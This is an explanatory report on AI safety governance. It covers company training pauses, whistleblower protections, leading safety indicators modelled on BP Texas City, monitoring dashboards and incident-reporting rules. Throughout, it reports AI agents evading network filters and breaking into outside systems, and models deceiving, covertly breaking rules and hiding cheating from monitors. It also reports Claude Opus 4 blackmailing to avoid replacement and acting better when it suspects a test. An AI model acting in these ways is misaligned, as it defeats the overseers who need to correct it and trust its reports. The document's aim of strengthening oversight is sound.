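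On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which resumed on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It started releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

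The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold. In August, OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new controls and let other work continue. On 18 August, it still described the update as a future task.

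OpenAI could argue that failing to rule out a threshold is different from reaching it, or that its new controls served as the missing standard. Its statement in May that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out weakens the first argument. OpenAI did not explain in either August announcement how a partial pause satisfied the rule. The company acted quickly and accepted delays, but outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its own procedure.

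It is equally hard to tell who made the decisions. Both announcements use "we" throughout and do not mention any executive, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The framework assigns such decisions to the chief executive or his designee, so one of them presumably approved the pauses, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its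 authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's committee has the power to block a release, and the shelved release is the nearest known case to its doing so. But the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the committee ordered or even recommended it. Who decided matters because an executive who shelves a model can revive it when the pressure grows. If the committee had halted the release, the executive would need to satisfy its members first.

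In August, Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The new Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the pause, though an April clarification had stressed that the company was free to pause whenever it thought best. The policy requires Anthropic to explain certain decisions to go ahead with a model, but not to record who ordered a pause.

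These decisions weaken the argument that competition makes it impossible for one company to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were both able to pause for a few weeks. But short pauses after embarrassing incidents are weak evidence about whether either would stop for a year, which is closer to what the old pledge might have required.

Most of the pauses affected training and testing, but most of the written procedures cover releases. OpenAI acknowledged the gap in August, when it called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had already introduced a faster procedure for training runs. Automated monitors examine what a model does and are meant to alert staff to anything suspicious within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish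 that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, engineers do not have to persuade a committee that something is dangerous before they stop it. The managers of the shuttle Columbia, by contrast, made their engineers prove that the spacecraft was in danger. If the monitors had flagged the blocked connection at the hypothetical company, the rule would have kept the engineer from filing it as a bug and moving on. The rule adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires, and it works only if the monitors notice the problem and the teams are willing to interrupt a costly run at night.

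### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The August pauses came shortly after OpenAI reassigned responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks, and accounts of that change conflict. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the report on the technology news site The Next Web, states that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

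OpenAI denied the main claim, with a spokesperson telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. When Constantin updated her article on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

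In both accounts, OpenAI divides the work by subject, but the accounts differ on whether the people who do it still form a team. The public evidence is not enough to settle this. In May the Frontier Governance Framework had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, but the spokesperson did not say in the statement whether anyone still held the post.

Constantin worries that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This could matter because some dangers come from a combination of abilities. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model that is strong at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might disable the monitoring OpenAI uses to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each write a reassuring report and miss this danger. The head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group could put the two findings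 together, but they would need the time and staff to do so.

### How can an employee object?

An employee who thinks managers have ignored a finding can use a speak-up channel, a formal way to report concerns outside the normal chain of command. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company must investigate promptly and update the board every quarter on all reports, whether or not it found them justified. It must also promptly tell the board about any report that proves correct and involves a material safety risk.

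Who receives a complaint matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions about models, so a complaint may concern the officer's own judgement. If a complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares in those decisions. In early 2026, Anthropic added an informal route for employees who only want to ask whether something might be a breach. This could help someone like the engineer with the blocked connection, who may not have known whether it was worth reporting.

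OpenAI's employees can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework under its Raising Concerns Policy. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and correct any problem it confirms. Employees may also request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so they can check whether leadership followed the advice. The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the board about employees' reports.

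California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. It requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

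SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed something odd in a log might not qualify. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but much dangerous conduct in AI is legal. SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, which excludes outside safety researchers and journalists.

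A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why that limit matters. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

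Korbak believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI's research leaders rejected this in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

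Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw any. Under SB 53, Korbak's internal warnings might count as protected disclosures if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but his conversations with METR probably would not, even though he says having them was his job.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. In an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, the three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees who don't know which rule the researchers broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it, so their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. The committee could reduce that fear by hiring an independent investigator to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the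 sensitive details.

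## Which indicators give warning before a serious failure?

In late 2004, consultants surveyed employees at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, and found widespread fear of a catastrophe. The refinery's managers accepted the findings, but the safety figure BP's executives trusted most was improving. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

### The Texas City explosion

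Workers were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, and faulty instruments failed to warn them that it was too full. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system, shot out of an open stack and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed nearby.

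The previous July, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was its "best ever". The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that other figures had been getting worse:

- Leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- The completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. Managers had removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003.
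- By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the fixes that followed from its own process safety investigations.

BP's executives considered stepping in but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery issued a plan warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

An injury rate mostly measures slips, falls and other accidents that hurt one worker at a time. Preventing these is called personal safety. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and it depends on sound pipes, working gauges and correct procedures. A refinery can lower its injury rate by fixing its handrails while its gauges deteriorate.

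After the explosion, BP appointed a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". BP tracked some more relevant figures but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. Staff also combined the refineries' figures, so formal reports to the refining division did not show how any single refinery was doing.

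The federal workplace safety regulator had a similar weakness because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes. A low injury rate could therefore reassure both BP's executives and the regulator, even though they were separate layers of oversight.

### The four tiers of RP 754

The Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to develop better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard called RP 754. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes four tiers, which run from lagging indicators to leading ones:

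- Tier 1 counts unplanned releases of material with serious consequences, such as harm to people or damage to property.
- Tier 2 counts releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 counts events that challenged the safety systems but stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2, such as a tower that workers filled beyond its safe limit.
- Tier 4 measures how well the company maintains its safeguards, for example by the share of inspections, training and safety fixes that staff complete on time.

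Companies convert Tier 1 and 2 counts into rates because a large refinery usually has more releases than a small one. They multiply the number of events by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 people work in a year, and divide by the total hours worked. A refinery with three events in two million hours has a rate of 0.3.

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, so the public can compare companies. Refineries have different equipment and hazards, so each company defines its own Tier 3 and 4 measures, mainly for internal use. The public therefore sees the figures that give the least warning.

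The drafting committee's membership may have made this outcome more likely. The American Petroleum Institute records that the labour unions withdrew in August 2009, and the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee had no environmental groups or community leaders. People who live near a refinery would have had more reason than its owners to ask for early warnings to be made public.

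Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written about Texas City, thinks it matters much less whether an indicator is leading or lagging than whether it measures how well the controls work. A count of near misses meets his criterion, even though people disagree about whether it is leading or lagging.

### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer disasters?

Many safety managers have believed they could prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a serious injury. If that ratio were fixed, a company that halved its minor accidents would also halve its serious ones.

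Later researchers doubted both the ratio and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, wrote in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody could check the original data, because the files no longer existed. He also cited American workers' compensation figures from between 1999 and 2003, when the frequency of claims below $2,000 fell by about a third but the frequency of claims above $50,000 fell by only about 7%.

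Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. There were too few fatal crashes to prove much, and the safer airlines may have reported more of their incidents. But the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of non-fatal incidents to fatal crashes.

The ratio of minor to serious accidents depends on the hazard. Paper cuts almost never kill anyone, whereas contact with a high-voltage cable often does. Preventing 200 paper cuts in an office does not make its wiring safer. Heinrich wrote about accidents of the same kind, but many of his followers counted all kinds together.

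### When is a near miss a warning?

A near miss gives the best warning when it shares a causal path with the disaster, so that one more failed safeguard would have caused the disaster. Texas City had many such warnings. The Chemical Safety Board found that the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three quarters of startups in the previous five years, and had stayed there for over an hour in nearly half of all startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records before the fatal startup, when the liquid rose even higher.

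An investigator can check whether a near miss shares a path with a serious failure by listing the steps in the near miss, identifying the safeguard that stopped it and asking whether that safeguard will be present next time. In the hypothetical company's near miss, a firewall blocked the agent's connection. After launch, agents would work on customers' systems, where that firewall could not stop them. The blocked connection was therefore a warning about the later break-in at another firm, whereas a complaint that the agent had been rude to a customer would not have been.

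An AI company has another reason to study a single near miss closely. It may run thousands of copies of the same model, so a tendency that appears in one run could appear in many others the same day.

This method relies on investigators to imagine how a disaster could happen, and Perrow's work on complex systems suggests that they will sometimes fail to do so. A company should therefore also examine a random sample of odd events that nobody thinks are dangerous.

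### Which measures could AI companies use?

AI companies could track the abilities of their models, how the models behave, whether the safeguards work and how the organisation responds.

| What it tracks | Measure | What a rise or fall could warn of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on a threshold test | A rise means the model could do more damage | Weak tools or short tests understate ability |
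| Behaviour | Out-of-scope actions per 1,000 runs | A rise means agents exceed their instructions more often | It counts only what monitors detect |
| Behaviour | Evaluation awareness, the share of tests in which the model recognises that it is being tested | A rise makes other test results less reliable | A model may recognise a test without writing so |
| Safeguards | Share of agent activity monitored | A fall leaves more actions unseen | The unmonitored part may be the riskiest |
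| Safeguards | Missed-detection rate in drills | A rise means monitors would miss more real breaches | Staged breaches may be easier to spot |
| Organisation | Number of overdue safety fixes | A rise leaves more known faults in place | Staff may mark a fix complete without testing it |
| Organisation | Days from event to detection | A rise gives harm more time to spread | Undetected events are left out |
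| Organisation | Share of releases on which safety staff were consulted late | A rise leaves less time to find problems | A brief email may count as consultation |

Companies usually try to build more capable models, so a higher capability score is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it becomes worrying when safeguards do not improve with it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes pairing key risk indicators, which measure the danger, with key control indicators, which measure the safeguards. When a risk indicator reaches a set level, the matching control indicator must reach its own set level.

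The hypothetical company could have required that, once a model broke into 15 of the 40 practice systems, monitors cover at least 95% of its activity and miss no more than 5% of staged breaches. The model's score of 17 would then have triggered a check on the monitors, even though it was below the threshold of 20 for restricting access.

Few companies have rules this precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, notes that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. That is a fair objection to fixing a capability test years in advance, but a weaker one to setting a minimum for monitoring coverage, because a company can measure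 its coverage now and revise the minimum later.

### What have the companies published?

Most published figures come from tests of models. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

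In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that special training had reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They designed the tests to provoke this behaviour, so neither figure shows how often it happens in ordinary use. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported finding deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic.

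Anthropic tested safeguard filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. It reported in early 2025 that the filters cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% figure resembles a missed-detection rate, but human attackers can keep adapting after a test ends.

The main monitoring commitments in 2026 were goals rather than results. OpenAI set a 30-minute target for alerting staff. Anthropic has promised an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for problems. It also wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Each goal could become a useful indicator if the company regularly published results, such as the share of alerts that arrived on time.

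None of these company publications gives the number of overdue safety fixes or the share of releases on which companies consulted safety staff late. Those figures would reveal few trade secrets, and Texas City suggests they can be among the most informative indicators.

The Future of Life Institute's company ratings do not show how often a company's monitors fail. In July 2026 the institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face. That one incident does not discredit the index, because a company can test its models well and still fail to contain them.

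Companies would also need common definitions. The American Petroleum Institute considers an indicator statistically valid only if it has a consistent definition and enough data. If one AI company counts every blocked connection as an out-of-scope action and another counts only successful ones, their rates are not comparable.

### A misleading dashboard

Suppose the hypothetical company gives its chief executive these figures for its agents. An alert here means an out-of-scope action that a monitor detected and an engineer confirmed.

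| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 | 20 |
| Agent runs | 100,000 | 125,000 |
| Share of runs monitored | 80% | 32% |
| Monitored runs | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Alerts per 1,000 monitored runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staged breaches detected in drills | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overdue safety fixes | 12 | 31 |

The company's alerts fell from 40 in the first quarter to 20 in the second, but the rate stayed at 0.5 per 1,000 monitored runs. The number of monitored runs also fell by half, from 80,000 to 40,000, because the company launched a new coding tool in April that its monitors could not read.

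If out-of-scope actions were as frequent in unmonitored runs as in monitored ones, the total rose from about 50 in the first quarter to about 63 in the second, because the agents did more work. The monitors would have missed about 10 of these actions in the first quarter and about 43 in the second.

The drill results make the trend look worse. The monitors caught 90% of staged breaches in the first quarter but only 60% in the second. If they caught real ones at the same rates, the first quarter's 40 alerts represent about 44 out-of-scope actions in the monitored runs, and the second quarter's 20 alerts represent about 33. Scaling up to all runs gives totals of about 56 and 104, so out-of-scope actions may have nearly doubled while alerts halved.

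These estimates assume that the unmonitored runs resemble the monitored ones. The total would be lower if the new tool did only harmless work, and higher if it gave agents more access. The company could check this by reviewing a random sample of the tool's logs. Small counts also vary by chance, so the chief executive should not conclude much from a change of a few alerts. The fall in coverage from 80% to 32% avoids both problems because the company knows exactly how many runs it monitored. It could have acted on that figure before any alert arrived.

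### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator can lose its value once people have a reason to improve the number itself, an effect known as Goodhart's law. At BP's Texas City refinery, bonuses rewarded good financial results and low injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP raised these bonuses even though three people had died at the refinery in 2004. According to the refinery's own plan, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. But removing an incentive can also do harm. The completion rate for safety tasks fell after BP stopped paying for it.

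An AI company that rewarded managers for fewer alerts would give them a reason to monitor less or make the monitors less sensitive. Rewarding wide coverage and prompt reports would be better. The company should also have someone other than the engineers choose the drills, so that the engineers cannot prepare the monitors for a familiar set of staged breaches. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that outside auditors define their own measures and protect them from gaming.

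Training can unintentionally distort a measure. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers described a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed its plan in its written reasoning. When they trained it with a penalty for such reasoning, it learned to leave the plan out, so their monitor raised fewer alarms even though the model kept cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

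An AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, and asked it to consider whether the scenario was real. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

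The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint. Anthropic obtained more direct evidence later that year with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model sometimes behaved worse.

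A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests is therefore reassuring only if evaluation awareness has not also risen. Even then, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, and Anthropic warns that future systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Companies can rely less on staged tests by measuring what agents do in real work, but this requires the monitoring coverage that the hypothetical company allowed to fall.

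## Which AI events must be reported, to whom and how fast?

AI companies can keep most of what they know about their own failures private. California and the European Union require developers to report certain serious events to a public authority, and New York will do so from January 2027. No US federal law requires such reports, although the White House has demanded them since October 2026. These authorities also define an incident differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no definition was generally accepted by July 2025, and governments have since added new ones.

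### State and European law

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, list four kinds:

- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
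- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deception category is the only one that does not require actual harm. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and covers only behaviour that shows the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

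New York's RAISE Act is similar, according to Kodama and Chen, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

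| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Much the same as in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches |
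| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

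For a large developer, the penalty for failing to report an incident can be much higher in the EU than in California. California could fine a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion at most $1 million, while the European Commission could fine it $300 million. California's law, SB 53, counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

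California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, not when it happens. A company with poor monitoring could take months to notice an event and still report it on time. Such delays are realistic, since Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and requiring companies to report more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither change was law by early December. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but the new legislature had yet to meet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra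 has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

A company that has to report within 48 hours will often not know what caused the incident. The EU's Code therefore separates the first notice from the explanation. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution, with the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any corrective measures. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. California could adopt the shorter deadline without encouraging companies to guess at causes if it also adopted the European follow-up reports.

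### The federal practices of October 2026

Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The document's formal term is "SI control incident" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

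A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits on their task, or the means by which humans oversee the agents. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires harm to anyone.

A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment, according to a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review. A definition based on hacking could miss the payment, because an agent with access to a company's bank account can misuse it without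 breaking into anything. The two kinds of incident can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another firm's servers.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. This excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The agencies want to know whether the agent departed from its task on its own. Engineers respond to a prompt injection by making the agent harder to trick, whereas after an uninstructed action they have to find out why the agent exceeded its task. Counting the two together would also make it hard to tell which problem was growing.

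TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls the exclusion a blind spot and objects that the NIST document addresses AI developers and not the outside organisations their agents have affected. Its author is an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, but he is right that an organisation suffers the same damage whether or not an attacker misled the agent. It may also take weeks to establish whether an attacker did so, and a company that wants few control incidents on its record has a reason to suspect that a hidden instruction misled its agent.

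The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** The operator gives each agent only the access its task requires and builds a way to shut it down quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Senior leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable before a run starts.
- **Detect.** Staff monitor the model, the software around it, the machines it runs on and the network. They can also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. They test whether an agent could deceive or disable the monitors.
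- **Respond.** The operator stops the agent, pauses similar ones and preserves the evidence, including actions that the system rejected. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them.
- **Recover.** Engineers rebuild the environment from a clean version and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** The company notifies the organisations whose systems its agents compromised, meets its legal duties, and voluntarily sends details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. It also informs the public where appropriate.

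In the recovery stage after an incident during training, the company should avoid repairs that make similar behaviour harder to detect later. Ordinary cybersecurity does not need this precaution. In 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for writing out plans to cheat, which made its cheating harder to detect.

These practices are voluntary, but the law firm expects courts, insurers and customers to use them as a benchmark for what a reasonable developer would do. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the new version may include a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, which could extend federal guidance well beyond training and testing.

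### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within a week it demanded incident reports, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force said AI companies had a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents. It did not specify a penalty or means of enforcement.

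The legal basis for this obligation is doubtful. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadline. The task force is not a regulator. Federal cybersecurity rules may still apply when an agent breaks into a computer system, but they would not cover every control incident. A company that ignored the task force would mainly risk damaging its relations with the administration.

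The task force is still working out how companies should report. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Clayton said soon afterwards that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due in February 2027.

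By November the task force was offering incentives as well as warnings. In *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News recounts a Bloomberg report of a meeting where officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months. The officials thought the existing standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Michael also described his work with AI companies on reporting protocols. The account relies on one unnamed official, and the task force does not appear to have published a finished process by early December.

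The delay also affects diplomacy. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither can tell the other about an incident that its own companies have not reported.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies can warn one another without waiting for governments. Under the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025, they share three kinds of information, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists:

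- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- threats that involve unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
- capabilities of concern that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it leaves out most of the harm an ordinary customer might suffer, including fraud and bad medical advice. It also leaves out developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and the Chinese companies. Because the agreement is between companies, it does not give the public or the victims of an incident any right to information.

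The agreement's three categories are exploitable flaws, people who attack a model, and a model's capabilities. An agent that quietly exceeds its task may not fit any of them. Members can still choose to discuss such an event, but the institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the companies have exchanged or whether any led to a fix.

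### One harmless form

The differences between these rules are easiest to see in a minor incident. Suppose the hypothetical company tests a new agent by asking it to fill in a practice copy of a building permit application. The practice page does not load, so the agent searches the web, finds the real form on a state agency's website and submits it with an invented applicant. A clerk notices that the address does not exist and deletes the application. The agent has not used a stolen password or hidden anything from its developer, and nobody is harmed. The case resembles Anthropic's visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

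The table also shows two variations. In one, a firewall blocks the form before it reaches the agency. In the other, an attacker uses hidden text on a web page to tell the agent to submit the form.

| Rule | The form reaches the agency | A firewall blocks the form | Hidden text told the agent to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No report | No report | No report |
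| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably no report | No report | Probably no report |
| Federal practices | Control incident, with a voluntary report | Probably a control near miss, with a voluntary report | Not a control incident |
| Task force's demand | Immediate disclosure | Unclear | Probably immediate disclosure |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Probably nothing to share | Probably nothing to share | Possibly an exploitable flaw to share |

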